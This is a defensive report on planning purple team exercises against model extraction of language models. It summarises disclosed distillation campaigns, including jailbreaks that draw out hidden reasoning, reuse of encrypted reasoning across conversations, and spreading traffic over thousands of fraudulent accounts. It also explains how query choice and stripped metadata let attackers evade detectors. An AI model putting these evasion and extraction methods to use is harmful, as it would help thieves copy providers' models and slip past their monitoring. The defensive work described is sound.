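# Purple team exercises for testing defences against model extraction attacks

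## What a purple team exercise is and what model extraction is

A purple team exercise is a planned security exercise in which attackers and defenders cooperate. The attackers imitate a real adversary, the defenders try to detect and stop them, and both groups show each other what they are doing so that the organisation can fix whatever the defences miss. Model extraction means using an AI model's answers to queries to reproduce its capabilities or recover protected information about it. Companies that sell access to large language models usually keep the model on their own machines and let customers send it text and receive its replies through an application programming interface (API). An extractor needs only this access. A purple team exercise on model extraction therefore imitates a dishonest customer to find out whether the provider notices, how soon, and what it does next.

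### Red, blue and purple teams

*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack. The blue team defends the organisation against it, and a neutral white team referees. In an extraction exercise, the red team writes and sends the queries, and the blue team is the people who monitor API traffic and investigate and suspend accounts.

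Purple teaming is a way of working, and many organisations that use it never form a permanent purple team. *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021), a widely available method from the security company SCYTHE, calls the exercise a "full knowledge" assessment, in which the red team explains each attack as it happens, the blue team shows what its tools recorded, and the two discuss what the defence should have done.

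A penetration test is narrower than a purple team exercise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks and other financial firms, describes conventional penetration tests as useful assessments of technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single isolated system. Such tests do not follow a whole attack through an organisation's people, processes and technology. A penetration test of a model API might show that a customer can exceed the rate limit, but not whether anybody would notice several hundred accounts that all stay below the limit and make the same kind of request.

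A covert red team operation follows the whole attack, but the defenders do not know about it. The European Commission includes this condition in its definition of the blue team because staff who know of a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which alters the outcome. In a purple team exercise, the red team does not try to hide from its colleagues, according to SCYTHE's *Why you should embrace purple team today*. This openness does not change an automatic detector's score, but an analyst who is waiting for an alert will probably pick it up faster than one who is not.

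Practitioners disagree about whether a purple team exercise should come before or after covert testing. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) places the main exercise after the covert phase, as a way of learning from it, and states that purple teaming is not meant to replace that phase. Two practitioners writing for the training organisation SANS would run the purple team exercise first, to establish that basic detection works and to get the teams talking. For model extraction, running it first seems better, because there is little point in covertly testing how analysts respond to an alert if no detector raises it.

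### The four steps of extraction

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is done without the provider's permission, usually through many disguised accounts. The model under attack is called the target model, and the copy is called the student model.

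Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide the process into four stages:

1. The attacker chooses queries, either from an existing collection of questions or by expanding a few seed questions through templates and follow-ups.
2. The attacker sends each query to the target model and keeps the answer.
3. The attacker trains the student model on the resulting pairs of queries and answers. If *q* is a query, *r* the answer used for training and *B* the query budget, the training set is *D* = {(*q*₁, *r*₁), …, (*q*_B, *r*_B)}.
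4. The attacker evaluates the student on material kept out of its training.

The fourth step is complicated because a copy can be good in two ways. Capability is how well the student performs tasks, and fidelity is how closely its answers resemble the target's. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the target and one with 8 billion as the student, and allowed each attack 1,000 queries. One attack trained the student on the target's full answers, while another, called Model Leeching, kept only the parsed answer text. The two students averaged almost the same accuracy over six tests (61.10% and 61.05%), but the first had a fidelity score of 0.337 and the second 0.073. A provider that searches the market for models that sound like its own would have little chance of recognising the Model Leeching copy. Conversely, *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*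 (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, points out that a copy can have high fidelity to a target that is itself inaccurate.

### Behaviour, parameters and hidden reasoning

Most extraction attacks on language models copy the target's behaviour. The attacker wants a student model that writes code or answers medical questions as well as the target does, whether or not the two models' internals are similar.

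Some attackers instead try to recover a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes recovering parameters or architecture from copying general or selected abilities. Researchers have pursued both aims. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries was enough to extract linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high fidelity, and that in 2024 researchers used carefully designed queries to recover part of the weights of production language models. Part of the weights is not a working copy, so a provider may reasonably rank this risk below the copying of behaviour. It still needs its own test, because the suspicious queries will look different.

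Some models produce intermediate reasoning before their final answer, which providers may hide and attackers may try to extract. Anthropic reports prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Because Claude writes this account after the fact, it may not match the reasoning that produced the response, but it can still serve as training data. Anthropic also describes a more direct attempt to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three US agencies have also documented attempts to extract reasoning.

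*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* distinguishes model extraction from direct model theft. In extraction, the attacker can query the model but has no privileged access to the file that holds its weights. Breaking into a network and copying that file is direct theft. Encryption, restricted access to storage and monitoring of large outbound transfers protect the file, but they don't stop a customer from extracting the model through queries, so an organisation worried about both attacks needs a separate exercise for each.

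### Why extraction is hard to test for

A single extraction query can look ordinary. Anthropic gives an example, modelled on prompts it has seen, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights supported by complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultant might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It is therefore more useful for a detector to judge a traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or more accounts, as a whole than to judge each query separately.

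The attacker's choice of queries strongly affects how visible the pattern is. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a detector that compares the mix of meanings in each window with that of past ordinary traffic. Across fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, it caught every window made up purely of extraction queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary windows. It did less well in the later benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the detector. There it recognised the attack that builds queries from templates and follow-ups, but could barely distinguish ordinary use from another attack that draws its queries from a fixed pool of natural-looking questions. A red team can therefore make the same detector pass or fail by its choice of queries, so a report that an attack was detected is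 of little use unless it describes the queries.

TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google's threat intelligence group describes the extractor as an adversary who uses legitimate access to probe a model at scale. Ordinary purple team exercises rely on traces that intruders leave on machines, such as altered files or new registry entries. An extractor with a customer account need not leave any. The blue team has to work from the text and timing of the queries, payment details and whatever else it knows about the account, and if it makes a mistake, it cuts off a legitimate paying customer. Resellers make this worse because they can mix the two kinds of traffic, as in a proxy network Anthropic describes that combined extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

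Once the attacker has collected the provider's answers, they train the student on hardware that the provider cannot see. They may first paraphrase the answers or translate them into French and back to remove any traceable signal. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says the attacker can then study the copy offline, fine-tune it for harmful purposes or use it to prepare further attacks, all outside the original's access controls and usage limits. RAND's *Model Extraction* adds that attackers can safely look for weaknesses in the copy before they turn to the original.

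A test of a bank's network can end when the red team reaches an agreed system, but extraction has no comparable end point inside the provider's own systems. The exercise can count exposure, meaning the number of answers collected before the blue team stops the attack, or the red team can train a student model and measure it. Counting takes much less work but can mislead, because loss does not grow in proportion to exposure. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised the query budget from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000, capability did not rise steadily, and the student trained by Model Leeching was markedly less accurate at 10,000 queries than at 1,000.

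### Where a defence can act

A provider can first defend against extraction when the queries arrive. A detector can examine windows of traffic, and checks on who may open an account also belong to this stage because they determine who can send queries. This is the only stage at which the provider can stop an attack before it has given away many answers. The weakness is that the detector has no information about what the sender intends to do with the replies.

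A provider can also modify the model's answers, a defence called response modification. Some methods make the text less useful for training, while others add a faint statistical signal that a student model should pick up. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, antidistillation sampling, a method of the first type, weakened the attack that expands seed questions but had little effect on plain training on the target's answers. Honest customers also receive the modified answers, so any loss of quality affects them too.

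Finally, a provider can examine a suspect model after its release, either by looking for the planted signal or by asking it probe questions and comparing its replies with the target's. The capability has already been copied by then, but the results can support a complaint, a lawsuit or an account ban. Neither method is currently reliable. In the same benchmark, planted signals often did not survive the student's training, and the probe method did not consistently rank extracted students above unrelated models. These experiments used open-weight models and mostly 1,000 queries, so the methods could work better or worse after a large campaign against a commercial model.

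Researchers have tended to study these defences one at a time. Bo Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for evaluating defences that alter answers, excludes query detection and assumes a naive attacker. A defence that fails its tests will also fail against better attackers, but passing shows only that it can withstand a naive one. A more basic problem, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), is that the field has no shared way to specify how strong an attacker a defence should withstand. The paper proposes stating how many queries and distinct prompts the attacker has and what the API permits, which anyone planning an exercise should write down in any case.

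### The public record

Searches of the web and research preprints up to October 2026 found no published account of a full purple team exercise devoted to model extraction. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because a provider that had would be reluctant to tell attackers which attacks it failed to detect.

The public work closest to a purple team exercise on model extraction comes from SCYTHE and from MITRE, a US non-profit. Version 4 of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* comes with three ready-made attack plans. One imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-backed group that targets critical infrastructure, another covers movement between machines with the Windows tool PsExec, and the third, AI Discovery, draws on MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None of the plans is named for extraction, although SCYTHE's announcement of the release, *Purple Team Exercise Framework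 V4*, lists model APIs among the things that adversaries already target. MITRE has also built its own material for imitating attacks on AI. Its initial scenarios, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), included prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a chatbot reads.

Teams therefore have to assemble a procedure for extraction from general purple team practice, extraction research and providers' disclosures about real campaigns. General practice supplies the roles and the habit of retesting, but practitioners developed it on network intrusions. The research supplies attacks and measurements under controlled conditions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided production services, so their results do not cover disguised accounts or tired analysts. Disclosures such as Anthropic's describe how attackers behaved when caught, but they come from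 companies with a commercial interest in the subject. There is least evidence on how these parts fit together, because none of the sources describes what happens between an alert from a benchmarked detector and an analyst's decision on whether to suspend a customer.

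## Choosing which attackers to imitate

The red team works from an emulation plan, which lists the attacker behaviours to reproduce and gives the order, scale and expected defence for each. For model extraction, the team has to write its own plan. The best sources are five accounts that AI companies and US agencies published in 2026. The accounts describe attackers of very different sizes, and all were written by the accusers.

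### The disclosed campaigns

Google published first, on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make the company's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. It said that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name the attacker or say how many accounts were involved.

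Eleven days later, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it left some of the clearest traces, including synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax reacted fastest, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

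OpenAI's case involved far fewer requests. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which the company calls protected reasoning. According to the Tribune, activity began at a low volume on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI observed 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. Investigators then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI said it had fully disrupted by 28 July. Some operators had carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to reveal it there. OpenAI gave no success rate, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the company called the requests attempts that did not necessarily succeed.

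The largest numbers are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report covering seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. These totals measure different things. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

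Some of the laboratories in the September report used questions written by real users. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and replayed them through Claude later. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. A detector for repetitive prompts may flag little forwarded traffic, because people wrote those requests in the course of their work.

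The US government added its own account on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Its description of their methods is more useful. The companies sent requests through cloud providers, through aggregators that obscure who the user is, and through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers for signs that a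 provider had tampered with them.

### What outsiders can check

None of the accusers has published the logs behind its claims. Anthropic says that it attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners corroborated the attribution in some cases. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company offered no technical evidence and declined to share more for security reasons. OpenAI also left open whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

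The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected them on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. The ministry's description of distillation is accurate, but it does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports later, in September.

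Independent researchers confirmed one of the weaknesses in early July. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got weaker models to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. The researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged the findings. These results support the claim that such extraction was possible, but are not evidence of who did it.

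Outsiders can also question the suspect models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got past the self-descriptions that several models had been trained to give. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Jamestown accepts that some of this distillation may not have been adversarial. A model could also pick up such statements from web pages that quote chatbots.

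Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 cannot have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have merged several rounds of training into one list. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

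The attacker's identity matters less in an exercise than in court, because the red team can imitate the 16,000 requests even if OpenAI blamed the wrong company for them. Planners should still treat the accusers' totals as rough estimates, since the accusers have a stake in the matter.

### Queries per account

The plan needs a number of accounts as well as a query budget, because the same number of queries looks very different from ten accounts and from ten thousand. Dividing the disclosed requests by the disclosed accounts gives the following averages:

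| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 (280 a day) |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 in the day |
| Three laboratories, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 (period unknown) |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 (13 a day) |
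| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 (6 a day) |
| OpenAI's spike, two days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 (2 a day) |

These averages are rough. The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that the 273 accounts sent all the requests that Anthropic counted over ten days. An average can hide a few very busy accounts. OpenAI counted only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so its users may have sent others. No average can be calculated for the cluster of 15,000 users because OpenAI gave no request total for it.

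Many providers limit how many requests an account can make. If the limit is *L* requests a day, an attacker who wants *Q* answers within *T* days needs at least *Q* / (*L* × *T*) accounts. Collecting a million answers in 30 days takes 334 accounts under a limit of 100 requests a day and 3,334 under a limit of 10. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, which would be enough under either limit. A limit of 10 requests a day would also make the service unusable for many honest customers.

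A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have slowed Zhipu, which sent about 280 per account, but not the average user in OpenAI's spike, who sent two matching requests a day. Under that limit, the same 4,000 users could have sent 800,000 requests in the two days, fifty times what OpenAI observed. A per-account limit therefore mainly forces the attacker to obtain more accounts, so its protection depends on how hard the provider makes it to open one.

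To catch a campaign like the one in July, the blue team also needs a reason to group its accounts into one traffic window, such as similar prompts, shared payment details or matching times of activity. A red team that sends 4,000 queries from one test account will probably hit a rate limit and learn nothing about how the provider handles the same queries from a thousand accounts. The plan should include at least one run with a few busy accounts and another with many quiet ones.

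### From reported behaviour to an emulation plan

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives red and blue teams common names for what they do and see. The three agencies mapped the campaigns to it. According to SecureWorld's summary, the mapping covers the resale infrastructure, access through fraudulent accounts, jailbreaks that draw out reasoning, and rapid moves to new models. The agencies also identified four behaviours that ATLAS did not yet include: evading regional and subscription restrictions with pooled accounts, routing all requests through a central system, stripping metadata automatically, and choosing routes by price.

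In the table below, "none" marks a behaviour from this second group. "Nearest" marks a match based on judgement, not one given by the agencies. MITRE revises ATLAS, so a team should check the names against the current version.

| Behaviour | MITRE ATLAS technique | Trace left in logs | Expected defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send variations of one prompt from many accounts | AI Model Inference API Access | Similar wording on a narrow topic, synchronised timing, shared payment details | A detector groups the accounts into one window and raises an alert |
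| Buy access from a reseller that mixes in other customers | Acquire Infrastructure | Related accounts with unrelated topics alongside repetitive prompts | Account checks link the accounts, and the detector finds the repetitive part |
| Try many ways of obtaining hidden reasoning, then scale up the ones that work | LLM Jailbreak | Many differently worded attempts, mostly failures, then a surge of similar requests | The model withholds its reasoning, and an alert comes before the surge |
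| Reuse protected reasoning from another conversation | Nearest: Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Reasoning data appears in a conversation that did not produce it | The API rejects the data and records the attempt |
| Move to reserve accounts after a ban | Nearest: Establish Accounts | The same prompts return from other accounts soon after the ban | The blue team searches by prompt pattern and finds the reserve |
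| Switch to a new model within a day of its release | Nearest: AI Model Inference API Access | A group of accounts changes model together | Detection already covers the new model on release day |
| Share premium subscriptions across a pool | None | New accounts reach maximum use at once, and usage is high for the price paid | Usage monitoring flags the pool |
| Strip identifying metadata from requests | None | Client details are missing or identical | The detector works from the text, and the blue team contacts the intermediary |
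| Forward real customers' requests | Nearest: AI Model Inference API Access | One account carries many unrelated people's conversations, perhaps in many languages | Account checks identify an undeclared reseller |

The disclosures support most of the traces, but the traces for reused reasoning and for a single account with many people's conversations are inferred from how those behaviours work. The red team should send a few requests before the exercise to check that these two traces appear, since a provider may not log the relevant fields. The expected defences are starting points, and a provider should replace them with whatever its own systems are supposed to do.

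The red team can turn the table into a plan by putting the behaviours in order. A plan based on OpenAI's case could start with ten accounts each sending a request or two a day for a week, then use 40 accounts to send 160 requests over two days. The second stage is a hundredth the size of the reported spike, with the same average number of requests per account. When the blue team suspends the first accounts, the red team switches to reserve accounts, as Alibaba did after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Each line of the plan should name the campaign it comes from, because nobody has reported an attacker who combines the spike in OpenAI's case with Alibaba's use of a reserve.

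Scaling down a campaign makes it harder to detect, because 160 similar requests are harder to find in two days of traffic than 16,000. A detector that misses the small version might still catch the full campaign, so catching the small version is more informative than missing it.

The red team can reproduce all this without stolen cards or false identities, because the provider can issue test accounts with the shared payment details, shared network addresses and similar sign-up dates seen in real campaigns.

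The red team should also attack older models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, its most capable generally available model, and gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there weaker. An exercise that covers only the newest model would not test for this switch. The red team should also run a separate test of access through other companies, where protections may be weaker. When OpenAI described its fixes for hidden reasoning, it was still working to extend the same protections to partner-hosted versions of its models, according to Tom's Hardware.

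### Smaller attackers

Most companies that sell a model will never face an attack on the scale of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, but none in 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. It suggested that a smaller provider might face, for example, a competitor that copies its custom model for financial data analysis to create a derivative product.

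A single customer copying a narrow classifier is an even simpler case. Suppose a company sells a model that sorts insurance claims into twelve categories. A customer submits 20,000 old claims, records the category the model assigns to each, trains a small classifier on the results and cancels its contract. The customer uses one account under its real name and pays the bill. The nearest technique in ATLAS is Extract AI Model, which is listed under Exfiltration via AI Inference API.

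A per-account limit works much better against this customer than against a network of thousands of accounts. At 100 requests a day, the 20,000 claims would take 200 days, and opening more accounts would mean inventing more companies. But the traffic may be what the customer is paying for, since an insurer with a backlog would also submit thousands of claims at once. Possible signs of copying are claims spread evenly across the twelve categories, when real claims would fall mostly into a few, or small changes to the same claim until its category switches. A customer that copies the model using only its real claims would show neither sign. The expected defence may then be a contract clause and a question from the account manager, and the exercise should test whether anybody would think to ask.

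### Which attacker to imitate first

A provider of a general-purpose model should probably begin with similar prompts from many accounts. Both Anthropic and the agencies describe this behaviour in detail, and a blue team that misses it would learn little from a subtler test. A company with one specialised model should begin with the single customer. Forwarded requests are better left for a later run, since the red team would first have to write realistic conversations or get permission to use real ones. For bought transcripts, the red team can imitate the reseller that collected them, since the buyer never contacts the provider and only the reseller is visible.

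The public record contains only campaigns that somebody detected, so a red team that copies any of these attackers exactly will mostly test defences against attacks that providers already know how to find. After the first run, the red team should change one behaviour at a time, for instance by replacing the repeated prompt with varied, natural-looking questions. If an alert then disappears, the blue team knows that the alert depended on the behaviour that changed.

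## Organising the red and blue teams

An extraction exercise needs people from outside the security department, because other teams usually manage customer accounts, run the API and decide whether to cut off a customer. Each person should know beforehand which decisions they are allowed to make.

### Who takes part and what they may decide

The core roles come from the 2021 version of SCYTHE's framework: sponsors, an exercise lead (which SCYTHE calls the exercise coordinator), threat intelligence analysts, a red team and several kinds of defender. The sponsors are managers who approve the goals, budget and scope, choose who attends and free those people from their daily work. The remaining roles in the table, and most of the decision rights, adapt this list to extraction. They are based on how the attack works, and nobody has published a test of them.

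| Role | Contribution | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Authority over both security and product teams | Goals, budget, scope and acceptable risk to customers |
| Exercise lead | Runs the sessions and keeps the record | Order and timing of the runs, and when to stop |
| Threat intelligence | Explains which attacker each behaviour comes from | Whether a run still resembles the real campaign |
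| Red team | Writes queries, operates test accounts, trains the student model | How to carry out each behaviour within the query budget |
| Security operations | Watches alerts and opens cases | Whether an alert becomes an investigation |
| Account abuse | Links accounts through payment and sign-up details | Which accounts to restrict or suspend |
| API engineering | Knows what the API records and returns | Changes to limits, logged fields and returned data |
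| Machine learning | Maintains the detector and judges what the queries could teach a student model | Detector thresholds and response modification |
| Legal and privacy | Check contracts and access to customers' prompts | Use of customer data and notices to outsiders |
| Customer support | Hears from honest customers whom the defences have blocked | What to tell customers, and when to escalate a complaint |
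| Cloud reseller of the model | Holds logs for the copies it hosts | Changes on its own platform |

At least one member of the red team should be able to train and test a student model, because the number of answers collected is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them. Network penetration testers may never have trained a model, so the red team will often have to borrow a machine learning engineer. Preferably, this should not be the engineer who built the detector, because that person knows its weaknesses better than an outside attacker would.

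According to Packt's *Roles and responsibilities*, the blue team manager usually leads the exercise, which helps to keep the response proportionate and avoid blocking production systems. But a manager who is responsible for the detector has a reason to choose attacks that it can catch. A project manager from outside both teams is a better lead if one is available, with the blue team manager advising on risks to the live service.

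A small company can run the exercise with fewer than eleven people. One engineer could play the attacker, another could look after both the API and the logs, and the account manager could represent customers. The exercise lead should still be someone other than the attacker, because the lead has to be able to stop the attack.

### Why a security team cannot do it alone

Security operations staff mostly watch the company's own machines, where a model extraction attack may leave no trace. Other teams each hold part of the evidence. The account abuse team may know that fifty accounts share a payment card, while a machine learning engineer sees that those accounts send nearly identical prompts. Either fact alone might have an innocent explanation.

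AI News makes similarly broad recommendations based on Anthropic's February disclosure: stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, safeguards in the API, and monitoring across many accounts. At most companies, no single team runs all of these measures.

Defences can suffer when teams do not share what they know. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a large federal civilian organisation through the SILENTSHIELD programme. The organisation's system administrators had spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security operations centre knowing. Its defenders also failed to monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was doing so.

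A model provider and a cloud reseller could easily make the same mistake about each other's logs. The reseller should therefore attend, or at least state in writing what it records and how quickly it can suspend an account. If it does neither, the exercise lead should record the hosted copy of the model as untested.

The exercise should include legal and privacy staff, partly because the blue team will read real customers' prompts while looking for the red team's. It should also include customer support, because a rule that catches the red team may also flag a legitimate customer, such as an insurer clearing a backlog of claims, and that customer will call support.

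### One behaviour from start to finish

SCYTHE sets out a sequence of six steps for each attacker behaviour. For variations of one prompt sent from many accounts, it would go as follows:

1. **Present the behaviour.** The exercise lead or a threat intelligence analyst explains which campaign used it, what the prompts looked like and how many accounts sent them.
2. **State the expected defence.** Each team says what it expects to see. Security operations might expect an alert within an hour, and the account abuse team might expect the shared payment details to link the accounts. The exercise lead writes these predictions down before anyone sends a query.
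3. **Carry it out in view of everyone.** The red team shares its screen and gives the exact time, the model it is querying and the identifiers of its test accounts.
4. **Look for it.** The blue team follows its normal process and shows the others any alerts or log entries it finds. The lead notes how long this takes.
5. **Adjust the detection and run the attack again.** If the detector judged each account separately, the machine learning engineer might group accounts that share payment details. The red team then repeats the same queries.
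6. **Move to the next behaviour.** The lead records the new result and any work left over, and the group starts again.

The second step, discussing the expected results, is easy to rush. Orchilles and Piazza, in *Building an Internal Red Team?*, recommend holding this discussion before the exercise with people from different management lines, because managers and staff may expect different results from the same attack. For example, a head of security might assume that the company blocks a behaviour, while its engineers know that the company only logs it. Writing the prediction down prevents anyone from claiming afterwards that they had expected no alert.

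Extraction fits the third step less well than an ordinary intrusion does. People can watch someone run a command in a few seconds, but an extraction campaign may send two requests per account per day. Squeezing two days of queries into ten minutes changes the timing that the detector relies on. It is better to send the first few queries in front of everyone, let the rest go out on the planned schedule, and reconvene after the last query. The red team can also start a slow run before the first meeting, as long as the blue team knows about it.

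The sequence suits some behaviours better than others. According to SCYTHE, attacks that the organisation does not block add little to an exercise unless somebody needs to highlight the problem. It prefers behaviours that may leave log entries, which help detection engineers write better rules, and behaviours that may raise alerts, which give analysts practice. By this standard, a provider that cannot recognise forwarded customer requests should discuss that attack before imitating it.

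Version 4 of the framework, from 2026, extends it to AI systems. SCYTHE says it covers how to decide which parts of an AI system to test and draws on MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of security risks in applications built on language models. The new version also includes cloud infrastructure in planning from the start, which should prompt a provider to list every partner that sells its model. SCYTHE adds a score from 0 to 5 for each outcome and five categories of gap, both of which apply to any kind of attack. It doesn't mention customer fraud or the training of a student model in either of its descriptions of the release, so an extraction team still has to add specialists in both itself.

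### A discussion exercise

In a discussion exercise, the participants talk through an attack without sending any queries. The European Central Bank (ECB) recommends this form when technical systems are unavailable or unnecessary, and notes that it lets managers and other less technical people take part.

The exercise lead can announce that it is Saturday evening and 4,000 accounts are sending similar prompts, half of them through a cloud reseller. Participants then have to say who can suspend the accounts, who has the reseller's emergency number, and who decides whether to leave an account running if it belongs to a hospital. An hour of this costs almost nothing and can show that nobody on duty at weekends has the authority to act.

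In a discussion-based exercise, people can only describe the defences as they believe them to be. Defenders at the organisation CISA tested would probably have said in good faith that their parent organisation was watching the outgoing traffic. A discussion also can't show whether the detector would raise an alert or whether the logs contain the field an investigator needs.

### An open live exercise

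An open live exercise uses real queries and follows the six steps above. It shows whether the logs hold the evidence, whether the detector finds it and whether a repair works. The ECB describes several ways a defence can fail, which the two teams can walk through together. The activity may not appear in the logs, may appear there without being recognised, or may raise an alert that an analyst misjudges, or the response may have no effect. For extraction, fixing each failure is probably a different team's job. For example, API engineers can add a missing log field, but they can't help an analyst who dismissed a genuine alert as harmless.

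This kind of exercise takes more work to prepare than a discussion, because the red team needs test accounts and queries, and the blue team needs access to production logs or a faithful copy. Its main limitation is that it doesn't test whether anyone would have looked at the alert on an ordinary day.

### A covert phase followed by joint work

SILENTSHIELD assessments are designed to find that out. The 2023 assessment lasted about eight months. For the first five, CISA's red team imitated a state-backed intruder without telling the defenders. It got in through an unpatched web server and a phishing email, and took over the organisation's entire Windows network. A fault in one of the red team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, but the organisation's monitoring did not classify it as abnormal.

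The security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always read the alerts as part of their daily routine. In an open exercise, the same detections would probably have counted as successes, because analysts would have been watching for them.

After reaching its initial objectives, the red team switched to a wider and often cruder mix of methods to attract attention. An extraction team could do the same by starting with varied, natural-looking questions and then sending more and more copies of one prompt. The point at which somebody reacts is a useful result, and the blue team gets an alert to work on even if it missed all the earlier activity.

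In the last three months, the red team met the organisation's technical staff every week. CISA withheld the filenames and network addresses the red team had used so that the organisation would develop and test its own detections. CISA also helped the defenders separate the red team's activity from other unexplained events, which might have come from a real intruder.

Both practices would also apply to extraction. The lead could tell the blue team that somebody had run an extraction campaign in the previous month, let the team search the logs, and reveal the test accounts only afterwards. Any similar cluster of accounts that the red team does not recognise may belong to a real attacker.

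CISA reports measurable improvements in response times but gives no figures, and it was assessing its own programme at one organisation. The case is good evidence that a covert phase can expose failures in routine practice, but weaker evidence that joint work afterwards fixes them faster than an open exercise would.

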